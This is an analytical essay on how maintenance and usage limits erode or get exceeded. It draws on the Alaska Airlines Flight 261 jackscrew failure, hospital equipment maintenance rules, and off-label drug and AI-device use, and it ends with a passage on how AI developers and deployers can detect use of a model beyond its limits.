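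The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traces how both maintenance intervals changed over 15 years in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003).

### The jackscrew and its nut

An MD-80 has a horizontal stabiliser, a small wing about 40 feet long, on top of its tail fin. Tilting it slightly keeps the aircraft balanced, so the pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. Hinges hold the back of the stabiliser, and a single long screw, the jackscrew, holds the front. An electric motor turns the screw inside a nut on the fin to raise or lower the front edge.

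The screw is hardened steel and the nut is a softer bronze alloy, so the nut takes nearly all the wear. No other part of the aircraft can do the nut's job. The designers gave it two spiral threads so that one could carry the load if the other cracked. But both threads rub against the screw whenever it turns, so they wear down together and the second gives no protection against wear.

Mechanics estimate the wear by measuring end play, the distance the screw can move up and down in the nut. A new assembly has 0.003 to 0.010 inches of end play, and mechanics must replace it if they measure more than 0.040 inches. A manager at Boeing, which merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, testified that a nut with 0.040 inches of end play was still ten times stronger than the heaviest load required, and that one with 0.080 inches was five times stronger. With that much spare strength, a few thousand extra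 hours between checks probably seemed harmless.

How long the reserve lasts depends on how fast the nut wears. The normal rate is about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours, and the manufacturer, then called Douglas, originally expected the assembly to last 30,000 hours without inspection. But soon after the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, entered service in 1965, airlines reported six assemblies wearing at 0.0056 to 0.0073 inches per 1,000 hours. Douglas changed how it made the screw and introduced the end play check.

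A few nuts still wore quickly. In 1984 the manufacturer blamed three cases on poor greasing and wrote to all operators, again advising them to grease the jackscrew every 600 hours. It repeated the advice in a 1991 letter, after another airline reported a nut wearing at almost six times the normal rate. Alaska's maintenance department received that letter.

### How the intervals grew

The table gives the intervals in flight hours. Alaska Airlines set the intervals between wear checks in months from 1988, and did the same for greasing from 1996, so the approximate figures depend on how much its aircraft were flying at the time.

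| Date | Greasing, Alaska | Greasing, manufacturer | Wear check, Alaska | Wear check, manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 600–900 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 600–900 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 600–900 | about 6,400 | 7,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 600–900 | about 6,400 | 7,000 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 600–900 | about 6,400 | 7,000 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 3,600 | about 9,550 | 7,200 |
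| After the crash | 650 | – | 2,000 | – |

Alaska's greasing interval exceeded the manufacturer's recommendation from 1988 until 1996. That year, a new maintenance plan for the MD-80, drawn up by manufacturers, airlines and the FAA, raised the recommended interval to 3,600 hours or 15 months. Alaska then lengthened its own interval to eight months, and the FAA inspector responsible for the airline accepted the change because it was within the new recommendation.

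The new recommendation was based on little engineering analysis. The planners moved greasing into the C check, a major inspection that covers many tasks at once, without analysing each task separately or considering the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours. Nobody consulted Boeing's design engineers, who didn't know about the change.

The FAA official who chaired the group testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval. Some data did support a modest increase. In a survey that the manufacturer published in 1991, MD-80 operators greased the jackscrew every 804 hours on average and DC-9 operators every 1,329 hours, yet the DC-9 nuts wore slightly more slowly. But both averages are far below 3,600 hours, so the survey is poor evidence of how the nuts would wear with much less frequent greasing.

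Alaska Airlines checked for wear at every second C check. In 1996 it extended the time between C checks from 13 to 15 months, which raised the time between wear checks from 26 to 30 months, or 15 percent. Its aircraft were also flying more, about 318 hours a month compared with 246 in 1988, so the interval grew by 49 percent when measured in flight hours. The NTSB gives this increase as 55 percent, which doesn't match its own figures.

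The manufacturer recommended a wear check every 30 months or 7,200 flight hours, whichever came first. Alaska was the only US airline that kept the limit in months and dropped the one in hours. The nut wears only when the aircraft flies, so the limit in hours was the more useful one.

To justify the 1996 extension, Alaska showed the FAA the faults that mechanics had recorded on five of its roughly 40 MD-80s. This review led the airline to keep shorter intervals for greasing certain wing doors and hinges, but nobody considered the jackscrew's wear check separately. The FAA approved the extension about a month later.

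### The last wear check

On 27 September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector in Oakland measured the jackscrew end play on the aircraft that later crashed. It was 0.040 inches, exactly the limit, and the inspector wrote that the nut should be replaced. Alaska Airlines had no spare jackscrew in stock, and the aircraft was due to leave three days later. On 30 September, a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the planned replacement because 0.040 inches was within the limit, and ordered a new measurement. Five readings gave 0.033 inches, and the aircraft returned to service on 2 October.

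The lead mechanic applied the rule correctly. The inspector had considered how much further the nut would wear before its next check, which the rule left out. At the normal rate, a nut would lose almost 0.010 inches in 9,550 hours, so one that started at 0.033 would reach about 0.043 by its next check, which is past the limit. With Douglas's original check interval of 3,600 hours, it would have reached only about 0.037. When Alaska lengthened the interval, it should have considered replacing nuts earlier.

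The NTSB also found that end play measurements could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches in either direction. Alaska Airlines had made its own version of the tool that mechanics use to pull on the stabiliser, and in tests its tools sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inches too low. The NTSB could not determine whether this had affected the 1997 check.

The next check was due in March 2000. By the time of the crash the aircraft had flown nearly 9,000 more hours. The NTSB calculated that the nut's threads would start to give way after about 0.093 inches of wear. Treating end play as a rough measure of wear, the nut must have worn at one of these rates, depending on which reading was right:

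(0.093 − 0.040) / 9 ≈ 0.006 inches per 1,000 hours

(0.093 − 0.033) / 9 ≈ 0.007 inches per 1,000 hours

The nut wore at six or seven times the normal rate, but airlines had reported similar rates in the 1960s. If Alaska had kept to the manufacturer's flight-hour limit, mechanics would have measured the nut at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash and could have found the damage.

### Missed greasing and longer intervals

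The nut wore quickly because it had no effective grease. Investigators found none on the working part of the screw, and the passage that should have carried fresh grease into the nut contained a dry, claylike residue. In laboratory tests, ungreased samples of the nut's metal wore about ten times faster than greased ones.

According to Alaska's records, a mechanic had greased the jackscrew in September 1999, four months before the crash. He told investigators that the job took about an hour, whereas Boeing estimated about four and a half. The NTSB concluded that he had missed the job or done it badly. Because four months without grease could not have caused all the wear, at least one earlier greasing must also have been missed or done badly.

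Alaska had also switched to a different grease in late 1997, before McDonnell Douglas had finished testing it. The NTSB ruled this out as a cause of the wear, but criticised the airline for changing the grease so soon after extending the interval. Any experience supporting an eight-month interval had come from the old grease.

How much the greasing interval contributed to the crash is debatable. The NTSB accepted that grease lasted the full eight months on Alaska's other MD-80s, so the interval caused trouble only when someone did the job badly. But it argued that a longer interval makes each failure more serious. If mechanics miss one greasing, the nut runs for two intervals on the same grease, which would have been 1,000 hours under Alaska's 1987 schedule and 5,100 under the 1996 one. If they miss two in a row, it runs for 1,500 or 7,650 hours.

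This argument is strong if mistakes are occasional, but weaker if the same mechanic makes the same mistake every time, because more frequent greasing would then help much less. A wear check could have revealed the damage whatever its cause, so lengthening the interval between wear checks was probably the more serious error.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was a loss of pitch control when the nut's threads failed, having worn down because Alaska had not greased them enough. It listed three contributing factors: the longer greasing interval, the longer interval between wear checks, and the lack of any device on the MD-80 to prevent disaster if the threads failed. It also held the FAA partly responsible for the two longer intervals because the agency had approved them.

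### Why each extension looked safe

Alaska's extensions of the greasing interval were easier to accept when compared with the previous interval than with the original one. The 1991 change added 20 percent and the 1994 change added 33 percent, but by 1996 the interval was five times as long as in 1987. If Alaska had asked in 1987 to go straight from 500 hours to 2,550, the FAA would probably have wanted much more information.

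Under a programme that the FAA authorised in 1995, Alaska Airlines could lengthen some maintenance intervals by up to 10 percent without FAA approval if it had data to justify the change. Each increase was based on the current interval, so eight increases of 10 percent would more than double it. Alaska's big extensions went well beyond 10 percent, but investigators couldn't establish what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for lengthening the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994.

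Airlines were also unlikely to find evidence against an extension. They did not have to record end play measurements that were within the limit, so end play could grow from 0.010 to 0.035 inches between two checks without anyone noticing how fast the nut was wearing. Longer intervals also meant fewer measurements, yet Alaska treated the absence of reported problems as evidence of safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of gradual change the "normalization of deviance". She introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets had been a known problem for years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers kept making repairs, the shuttle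 kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

In Vaughan's account, NASA repeatedly went through the same cycle. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and NASA launched. The accepted risk then became the standard for the next review. Each decision differed only slightly from the one before, but the standard was much looser in 1986 than in 1977.

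Vaughan, who had expected to find that managers broke the rules, told Times Higher Education that the actions she had mistaken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Alaska's case was similar. The FAA had approved the airline's 1996 extensions, and the lead mechanic who kept the worn nut in service was applying the published limit, so punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented either decision.

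Other parts of the Alaska case fit less well. NASA's engineers repeatedly saw evidence of trouble and explained it away, whereas Alaska wasn't collecting much evidence. And the 1996 greasing interval did not deviate from the manufacturer's recommendation. The manufacturer had changed that recommendation without reviewing the reasons for the old one.

A more serious objection to Vaughan's idea is that it is much easier to apply after an accident than before one. Airlines often lengthen maintenance intervals for good reasons, and some recommended maintenance turns out to be unnecessary. A series of small extensions without an accident could therefore be a sensible use of experience or the start of a disaster, and a manager can't tell which by calling it "normalization".

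The NTSB recommended that the FAA ensure the interval for each critical maintenance task takes account of the original designers' assumptions, is supported by technical data, and leaves enough margin for someone to miss the task or do it badly. Alaska Airlines' 1996 interval for checking wear would have met none of these requirements.

### Service bulletins and airworthiness directives

A manufacturer that finds a fault in an aircraft in service usually issues a service bulletin, which tells operators how to check for the fault or repair it. A bulletin is advice, even if it is marked urgent, and so were the letters about greasing the jackscrew every 600 hours. An airline can make a recommendation binding on itself by writing it into its FAA-approved maintenance programme, but it can later ask to change the programme, as Alaska did.

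The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft, engines or parts of the same design. By law, an operator may not fly the aircraft without complying. A directive often makes a manufacturer's existing advisory bulletin mandatory, and the FAA can change the bulletin's deadlines or the list of aircraft it covers.

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments before issuing the final one. Airlines may object that the inspections cost too much or that they can't finish them by the deadline. Such comments can be useful, because an impossible deadline would ground aircraft that are probably safe. But the aircraft keep flying while the FAA considers the comments. In an emergency, the FAA can issue the directive immediately and take comments afterwards.

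Within weeks of the Flight 261 crash, the FAA issued a directive that referred to a Boeing alert service bulletin on the jackscrew. Under this and a later directive, airlines had to grease the jackscrew every 650 hours and check its wear every 2,000. Alaska could not extend these intervals under its own programme, though it had been free to exceed the similar greasing interval in the 1984 and 1991 letters.

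Even the legal limit may not have been strict enough. In aviation, it is standard practice to allow at least two inspections before a known type of damage becomes dangerous, in case a mechanic misses it the first time. For a nut that has just passed a check at 0.040 inches, the longest suitable interval is:

interval = (0.093 − 0.040) / (2 × wear per hour)

This gives an interval of about 3,600 hours at the fastest wear rate reported in the 1960s, 0.0073 inches per 1,000 hours. That is the same as Douglas's original interval. But a nut on a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9 wore at about 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours after grit got into the grease. At that rate the interval is less than 1,800 hours, so the NTSB warned that 2,000 hours might be too long. The FAA replied that the nut was strong and that mechanics could spot debris when they greased it.

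### Southwest Airlines Flight 1380

A maintenance recommendation can also fail by not covering the part that is about to break. On 17 April 2018, the left engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 failed at about 32,000 feet on the way from New York to Dallas, according to the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization*. A fan blade had broken off because of a fatigue crack at its root. It hit the case around the fan, and parts of the engine's outer cover came loose. A piece of the cover then struck the fuselage, as AVweb reports, and a window came out. One passenger died after being partly sucked through the opening, and eight others had minor injuries. The crew landed in Philadelphia.

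Southwest had a very similar failure 20 months earlier on Flight 3472, with the same types of aircraft and engine. The Wikipedia article *Southwest Airlines Flight 1380* says that the engine's maker, CFM International, then called for ultrasonic inspections of fan blades selected by serial number, time in service or number of flights. The engine that failed in 2018 did not meet the criteria, so Southwest had not inspected it ultrasonically. The article calls CFM's document a "service directive", but it was not an airworthiness directive, which a manufacturer cannot issue.

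If this account is right, Southwest did not ignore CFM's advice on this engine. The FAA had not finished its own rule on the inspections when the accident happened, and it issued an emergency order after the passenger's death. But finishing the rule earlier would have led to an inspection of this blade only if the rule had covered more engines than CFM's criteria did.

Mechanics had inspected the blade using fluorescent penetrant, a dye that seeps into surface cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, reports that these inspections, which were required at the time, had missed the cracks. An ultrasonic inspection instead sends sound into the metal and detects the echoes. Repeating the dye inspection more often might have helped, but a method that could find smaller cracks would have been better.

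Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB chairman, said the accident also showed that a fan blade "can fail and release differently" than in the engine's certification tests. He wanted manufacturers to examine the blades and make sure that the structure around the engine would hold together. Better inspections make a broken blade less likely, but they can miss a crack, and a stronger structure could then protect passengers.

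## Hospitals that may depart from manufacturers' instructions

US hospitals have long serviced some of their equipment less often than its manufacturers recommend. Alaska Airlines did the same with its jackscrews, and 88 people died, but hospitals can often justify the practice better. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, tried to stop much of it in hospitals in 2011, then allowed it in 2013 under detailed conditions. Doctors may similarly prescribe drugs for uses that regulators never approved, though the evidence for doing so is more mixed.

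### The 2011 memo

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must keep their equipment at an acceptable level of safety and quality. On 2 December 2011, CMS explained what this meant in a memo, *Clarification of Hospital Equipment Maintenance Requirements*. Critical equipment included life-support devices, scanners and anything else whose failure could seriously injure or kill someone. Hospitals had to service it at least as often as the manufacturer recommended. They could service other equipment less often if they had evidence that this was safe, but they still had to carry out every task the manufacturer listed, in the way it specified.

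An example in the memo supports more flexibility than CMS was granting. A car's manual recommends an oil change every 5,000 miles, but the owner drives only 1,000 miles a year. Following the manual would leave the same oil in the engine for five years, so the owner should probably change it once a year. A manufacturer has to write one schedule for all its customers, and that schedule can be too lax for some and too strict for others.

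According to Diiulio (2012), CMS was trying to clear up confusion between conflicting standards, and most hospital engineering departments were already doing something other than what the memo called for. No equipment failure had prompted it. Bonner (2013) reports in *Room for debate* that since 1994 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US health care facilities, had let engineers start from the manufacturer's advice and depart from it as their experience warranted. This surprised some of the people who operated the machines. Liana Watson of the American Society of Radiologic Technologists said the society's members had assumed that the engineers were following the manufacturers' advice.

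George Mills, the Joint Commission's director of engineering, said that its approach had not led to one adverse event in 17 years. That would be more persuasive if hospitals reliably reported their own maintenance errors. Binseng Wang, an engineer who has campaigned for more flexible rules, admits in a 2018 article that very few people who service equipment are willing to report theirs.

In a 2014 article, Wang also estimated that complying with the memo would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion nationally. At the time he worked for Aramark, a company that services hospital equipment, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he made the reasonable point that engineers who spend more time on unnecessary inspections have less time to help nurses use equipment properly or to deal with badly set alarms.

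### What CMS allowed in 2013

On 20 December 2013, CMS replaced the memo with S&C 14-07, which let hospitals change both the maintenance schedule and the maintenance tasks through what CMS calls an alternate equipment management programme. *Hospital Equipment Maintenance Requirements* (2013) gives the new memo's main points.

| Equipment | 2011 memo | 2013 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as life support | Manufacturer's schedule and tasks | Alternatives allowed |
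| Non-critical | Longer intervals allowed, manufacturer's tasks | Alternatives allowed |
| Imaging | Manufacturer's schedule and tasks | Manufacturer's schedule and tasks |
| Medical lasers | No separate rule | Manufacturer's schedule and tasks |
| New, with too little service history | Manufacturer's schedule and tasks | Manufacturer's schedule and tasks |

The biggest change was for critical equipment such as ventilators, for which a hospital could now write its own maintenance schedule. Other rules still required it to follow the manufacturer's instructions for maintaining alcohol hand rub dispensers.

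CMS added the conditions to its inspectors' manual in *Revised State Operations Manual (SOM) Hospital Appendix A* (February 2014). A qualified person, such as a clinical engineer, has to decide whether a departure is safe. That person must consider how a failure would harm patients, how many it would affect, whether a spare is available and how often similar devices have failed. The answers can differ within one hospital, since a slightly inaccurate scale may do little harm in an adult clinic but could be very dangerous in a neonatal intensive care unit.

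For each type of equipment in the programme, the hospital must record:

- the risks to patients and staff
- the alternative tasks and intervals, and the reasons for them
- how the tasks differ from the manufacturer's, if the hospital can obtain the manufacturer's recommendations
- the dates of the work and any further action it required
- any equipment failures, and whether they hurt anyone

The hospital must also investigate whether its own schedule caused a malfunction, and use performance data to decide whether the schedule needs changing. Inspectors concentrate on the critical equipment. A hospital that chooses an alternative must follow it strictly, so it cannot use the programme to excuse work that its staff missed.

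In one of the manual's examples, a hospital measures the capacity of its batteries for some time and finds that they stay above the required level well past the recommended replacement date. It then replaces them a year later than the manufacturer advises. The hospital has directly measured whether the batteries still work, whereas Alaska Airlines had relied on an absence of reported problems.

### Why age limits often achieve little

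The reasoning behind these programmes comes largely from the airline industry. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a study that the US Department of Defense paid for, set out what United Airlines had learned about maintaining aircraft. Airlines had traditionally overhauled or discarded parts at a fixed age. Nowlan and Heap concluded that for complex items, meaning those that can fail in many ways, age limits have "little or no effect" on the overall failure rate unless one kind of failure dominates.

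This is easiest to see with a part that fails at random. Suppose a circuit board fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and its risk doesn't change with age. The chance that it will fail in the next 500 hours is:

1 − e^(−500/10,000) ≈ 4.9 percent

The formula does not include the board's age, so replacing an old board with a new one costs money without changing the risk. If some new boards have manufacturing faults that show up in their first weeks, replacement makes a failure more likely. Wang reports this problem with certain new steriliser valves.

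Other parts do wear out. WBDG, an online guide to building design, recommends fixed intervals for parts that suffer abrasion, corrosion or fatigue, or whose failure is otherwise clearly linked to age. The jackscrew nut on Flight 261 was one of these parts. AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* reports that studies of this kind found six patterns of failure, and that age was not the main cause of failure for most aircraft components outside the structure.

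Nowlan and Heap based each part's maintenance on what would happen if it failed, rather than recommending less maintenance across the board. If the failure could endanger the aircraft, or if the crew wouldn't notice it, the part needs scheduled maintenance. If maintenance cannot make a dangerous failure unlikely enough, the manufacturer has to redesign the part. For all other parts, maintenance is worth doing only if it costs less than the failures it prevents.

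The study also distinguished replacing a part from inspecting it. A defibrillator may sit unused for weeks, and a fault could go unnoticed until a patient's heart stops. Replacing its circuit boards every few years might not help, but regular testing would reveal the fault in time. The study therefore doesn't support a hospital dropping an inspection on the grounds that age limits don't work.

Nowlan and Heap recommend that an airline without data on a part start cautiously and change its programme as it gains experience. CMS's rule for new equipment follows the same logic. But hospitals can't easily copy the rest of the method. Wang argued in 24x7 (2016), a trade magazine for hospital engineers, that makers of medical equipment often refuse to disclose how their products fail, and that US rules forbid hospitals to redesign them.

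### Wang's failure data

In Wang's alternative, evidence-based maintenance, engineers try different schedules and compare the results, so they do not need to know a device's inner workings. When they finish a job, they record the cause of any fault using one of a small set of codes. A broken circuit board usually counts as unpreventable. The most important codes cover faults that maintenance could have prevented or predicted, faults that are about to happen (such as a fraying power cord), hidden faults (such as a monitor that has lost its calibration), and faults that a repair caused. If these faults become more common after a hospital lengthens a maintenance interval, the hospital should consider shortening it again.

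Wang presented Aramark's results in a conference talk reported by 24x7. Over ten years, the company looked after about 1 million devices a year and received reports of 518 incidents involving them. It investigated 476, attributed 202 to failures of equipment or accessories, and found six (about 1.3 percent of those investigated) that might have come from maintenance errors. Other estimates are also low. Fischer (2022) reports preliminary results from an international study in which maintenance and servicing caused less than 1.5 percent of device problems. For the United States, DOTmed News gives a range of 18 to 172 reported incidents a year, a spread that shows how poor the reporting is.

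These figures suggest that hospital equipment is generally well maintained. They are weaker evidence for departing from manufacturers' advice, because they include equipment that engineers serviced exactly as the manufacturer recommended.

Aramark's direct comparison is more relevant. Of the device types with enough data for a conclusion, 4 percent did better under the alternative approach, 3 percent did better under the manufacturer's, and the rest showed no difference. If that is right, much of the extra work manufacturers recommend has no effect on failures. However, Aramark was judging its own work, and the comparison could mislead if engineers chose alternative schedules mainly for sturdier or less heavily used devices.

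Wang acknowledged that it takes a very large amount of data or a long time to gather the evidence. Common faults are manageable. In *Evidence-based medical equipment management*, a study of one hospital's records from 2012 to 2016, the pattern of faults became stable with more than 50 sets of data. Rare, serious failures need far more. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95 percent confident that a device fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 years of use. Even if it sees no such failures at all, it needs this many years of use, added up across all its devices:

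n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,994

A hospital with 12 ventilators would have to monitor them for about 250 years to gather this evidence itself, so it can only get it from other hospitals or a large servicing company. CMS lets hospitals use published data from recognised sources. It also extended alternative programmes to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and so need outside data the most.

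A reader of Wang's 2016 article asked how the many departments that record only whether a device passed or failed its inspection could show that a longer interval was safe. Wang replied that failure codes were enough, and that departments didn't need to write down every reading now that digital electronics had replaced parts that drifted. That is reasonable for a circuit board, but a battery or a seal deteriorates gradually, and staff could see the decline in the readings before the first failure. A hospital that lengthens the interval for such parts ought to keep those readings.

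### Manufacturers' objections

The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, which represents manufacturers, argued that their standards are the best available. According to Kauffman in *CMS Updates Imaging Equipment Maintenance Standards for Hospitals*, the alliance reasoned that manufacturers develop the standards while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is clearing a device for sale and revise them throughout the product's life. Watson went further and said the FDA had approved the recommendations.

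Wang disputes how much this proves. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and effective, but according to his 2016 article, the FDA doesn't require them to show the same for their maintenance schedules, only to provide instructions where a device needs servicing. So a hospital that wanted to service a pump every two years had to give CMS evidence, while the manufacturer that recommended yearly service might have had none. In 2013, however, the head of the FDA's device centre said that it had shared its concerns about the issue with CMS, according to The Gray Sheet's *AAMI Letter Defends And Clarifies Its Standard On Hospital Equipment Maintenance*.

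Manufacturers may also recommend more maintenance than most customers need. Malcolm Ridgway, another hospital engineer, told 24x7 that manufacturers' advice has to assume the heaviest use. A manufacturer that sells service contracts also has a financial reason to recommend more maintenance. But hospitals save money by doing less maintenance, so both sides' claims need checking.

The objection is strongest for imaging. A scanner can go out of adjustment without the operator noticing, and Watson warned that staff could then expose patients to too much radiation. A hospital might scan thousands of people before anyone found the fault. This is a good reason to test scanners often, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer's schedule is right, and other devices can also go wrong unnoticed.

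Wang called the imaging exclusion a political compromise, because the regulation CMS cited requires only periodic inspections and prompt correction of hazards. Five members of Congress had written to CMS to oppose looser rules, and Kauffman notes that most were from Pennsylvania, which has a large device industry. That makes Wang's explanation plausible, though the members may also have worried about patients.

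A more practical problem is that hospitals may not have the manuals. A hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions for new equipment, but Wang reports that the FDA does not require manufacturers to provide their service manuals, except for lasers. To comply, the hospital may have to buy a service contract from the manufacturer. Without the manual, it also can't later compare its own maintenance schedule with the recommended one. Manufacturers that want customers to respect their limits should at least let customers read those limits.

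### Off-label prescribing

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses and patients after reviewing the maker's evidence. Off-label use means prescribing it for another use, or for a patient the approval doesn't cover, such as a child. This is generally legal in the United States because the FDA regulates what companies may sell and how they describe it, while the states license doctors and regulate how they practise. It is often sensible too, because companies have little reason to pay for trials of a new use for an old, cheap drug, and a doctor may have a patient for whom every approved treatment has failed.

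A drug company that wants to advertise a new use for a drug normally has to get that use approved first. Otherwise, it could win approval for one narrow use and then market the drug for any other without running more trials. Companies have challenged these restrictions in court, and judges have often been sympathetic, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter that supports the restrictions. Because of the restrictions, doctors have to get much of their information about off-label uses from other sources, even though the company often knows the most about the drug.

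*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) measured the harm from off-label prescribing by following 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions. The Rheumatologist reports that 11.8 percent of these prescriptions were for off-label uses, and that 80.9 percent of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong scientific evidence. So for most off-label prescriptions in the study, doctors were not acting on good trials that a slow regulator had yet to catch up with.

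Pharmacy Times gives the rates of adverse drug events, which are harms that patients suffer from a drug. For every 10,000 months that patients spent on a drug, there were 12.5 events with on-label use and 19.7 with off-label use. Without strong evidence, the off-label rate was 21.7. The rate for off-label use with strong evidence, x, can be estimated from these figures if patients took both groups of drugs for about equally long:

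0.809 × 21.7 + 0.191 × x = 19.7

This makes x about 11, close to the on-label rate, but the estimate is rough. It would be about 14 if prescriptions without strong evidence accounted for 75 percent of the time instead of 81. Either way, most of the extra harm seems to have come from uses that lacked good evidence, and the label itself made much less difference.

The gap between 12.5 and 21.7 is about 11 extra events a year among 1,000 patients. Some of the patients prescribed drugs off-label were probably frailer to begin with. 2 Minute Medicine gives the increase as 54 percent, rather than the 74 percent in the raw rates, because the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, though they may not have been able to adjust for all of them. A researcher quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* pointed out that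 companies may have left such patients out of their trials because they were vulnerable.

The study also counted harms but not benefits. An off-label drug that causes more side effects can still be the right choice for someone with a serious illness and no better option. For a mild complaint, even a small extra risk is hard to justify if nobody has shown that the drug works.

Doctors could learn more from off-label use if they recorded why each patient takes a drug and what happens next. Robyn Tamblyn, one of the researchers, proposed in McGill University's *BEWARE* that electronic health records should track this. About 70 percent of the adverse events in the study occurred within a year, so these records would show most of the harm fairly soon. CMS already asked hospitals that wrote their own maintenance schedules for something similar, but doctors who prescribe off label generally have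 no duty to collect results.

### Off-label use of AI devices

Federal law gives doctors much the same freedom with medical devices, including those that use AI. Suppose the FDA has cleared a program to find collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays, and a hospital starts using it on children. The program will accept the images and produce results that look just like its results for adults. A doctor who prescribes a drug can watch how the patient responds and stop the treatment, but if the program misses a collapsed lung, the doctor may learn of it only when the child gets worse.

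When a hospital switches on AI software for every patient, as hospitals did with the Epic sepsis model, nobody weighs the risk for each one. The usual defence of off-label use, that a doctor has judged it best for a particular patient, therefore applies poorly. The hospital's decision is more like changing the service schedule for all its ventilators, so it should have to meet similar conditions.

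In one respect, AI software is easier to test than a drug. The hospital can run it on old X-rays whose diagnoses it already knows, without putting any child at risk. If the program finds about 90 percent of collapsed lungs, and the hospital wants to know the true figure to within 5 percentage points either way, it needs this many X-rays of children who had the condition:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

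If 2 percent of the children's X-rays show a collapsed lung, the hospital would have to search about 6,900 X-rays. A children's hospital could probably do this, and a small general hospital could ask a children's hospital for its results. Because the test is safe and fairly cheap, using AI software off label without evidence is harder to excuse than prescribing a drug that way.

The hospital would still have to check the program after switching it on, because the hospital's patients and X-ray machines will change. A radiologist would also need to keep reading the children's images, at least until the hospital knew how often the program failed. If the hospital decided against using the program on children, it could enforce the recommended limit by having the software check the patient's age in the image file and stop if the patient is a child.

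A doctor who asks a general chatbot for a diagnosis is doing something different from prescribing a drug off label, because the chatbot usually has no approved medical use. A regulator has found the off-label drug safe and effective for at least one purpose, while a hospital that relies on a chatbot usually has no such finding.

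## How use beyond the limits can be detected

Whether anyone notices that an organisation has used an AI model beyond its usage limits depends on the kind of limit and on what the observer can see. Most organisations that exceed the limits keep no records that an inspector could read, and some don't know they have exceeded them. By contrast, a US hospital that writes its own maintenance schedule has to keep such records.

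### Who can see what

The table gives the main signals that each observer has.

| Limit | Developer selling access | Developer of open weights | Deployer | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | Tokens in each request | None from private servers | Tokens in each request; text its software cut off | Answers to test inputs of known length |
| Field of use | Text of requests and answers | Advertisements, press reports, complaints | Text, plus who the users are and what they do with the answers | Advertising; answers to test questions |
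| Load and settings | Request rate, settings, program sending the requests | Tests of hosts that sell access | Its own configuration and server logs, or what its host discloses | Statistical tests of the answers |
| Version | Model name in each request | Download counts | Name or file of the model it runs | Changes in the answers to saved prompts |

A developer that sells access to a model already logs most of the data needed to detect such use, because it bills by the token and needs the model's name to process a request. It can easily compare this data with a limit if somebody has set the right one. The Patriot missile system's computer at Dhahran counted the time since its last start, but nobody had told the crew what count was too high. A log can also show that a customer sent 100,000 tokens without showing that the model overlooked a clause in the middle of them.

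The developer of an open-weight model has the least information about how the model is used. Without telemetry, which is operating data that some software records and sends to its maker, the developer can't even tell that a hospital is running the model on a private server. The developer can buy access from hosts and test their answers statistically, as other customers can, but only when those hosts sell to the public.

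The deployer is usually best placed to detect use beyond the limits, because only it knows what happens after the model answers. If a bank's staff have started drafting loan agreements with a tool meant for summarising reports, the bank could find out by reading a sample of its logs. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, but most deployers will have to decide whether to monitor theirs.

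### Inferring the field of use

A request contains no reliable statement of what the answer is for. A question about the right dose of ibuprofen for a small child could come from a parent, a nursing student or a company selling an unlicensed medical app. Developers therefore have to infer the field of use from the content, usually with classifiers. A typical classifier gives each text a score, such as the probability that it contains medical advice for a particular person, and the developer flags texts that score above a threshold.

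A single flagged request is weak evidence, so it helps to count flags for each account. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement of its practice, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions and reviews. Staff handle unclear cases and audit the classifiers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining the company's own detection with reports from users, who may notice things a classifier would miss.

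The standing instructions that a deployer gives the model are probably the best clue. An app maker has to describe its product to get suitable answers, so the maker of a talking teddy bear is likely to mention the teddy bear in its instructions. A developer could search for such descriptions without reading any child's conversation. But a deployer with something to hide can write vague instructions, and breaches of some limits, such as the rule that a qualified person must review a ranking of job applicants, leave almost no trace in the text.

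Developers can also study usage without examining individual customers. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title, such as "help with tax forms". The system discards groups that include too few people, and analysts read only the titles and general descriptions of the rest.

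This method is suited to detecting common departures from a limit. If hundreds of companies were using a general assistant to rank job applicants, that use would appear as a group, and the developer could publish clearer guidance or test the model for that purpose. But if only one company used it to set insulin doses, the privacy protections would probably hide that use, even though it would be the most important to detect.

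### Checking whether a request is in scope

A deployer can detect use beyond the limits more easily than a developer because the deployer knows what its product is for. It can check each request before the model answers and reject those outside the product's scope. For example, a bank's assistant could decline to discuss a customer's chest pain.
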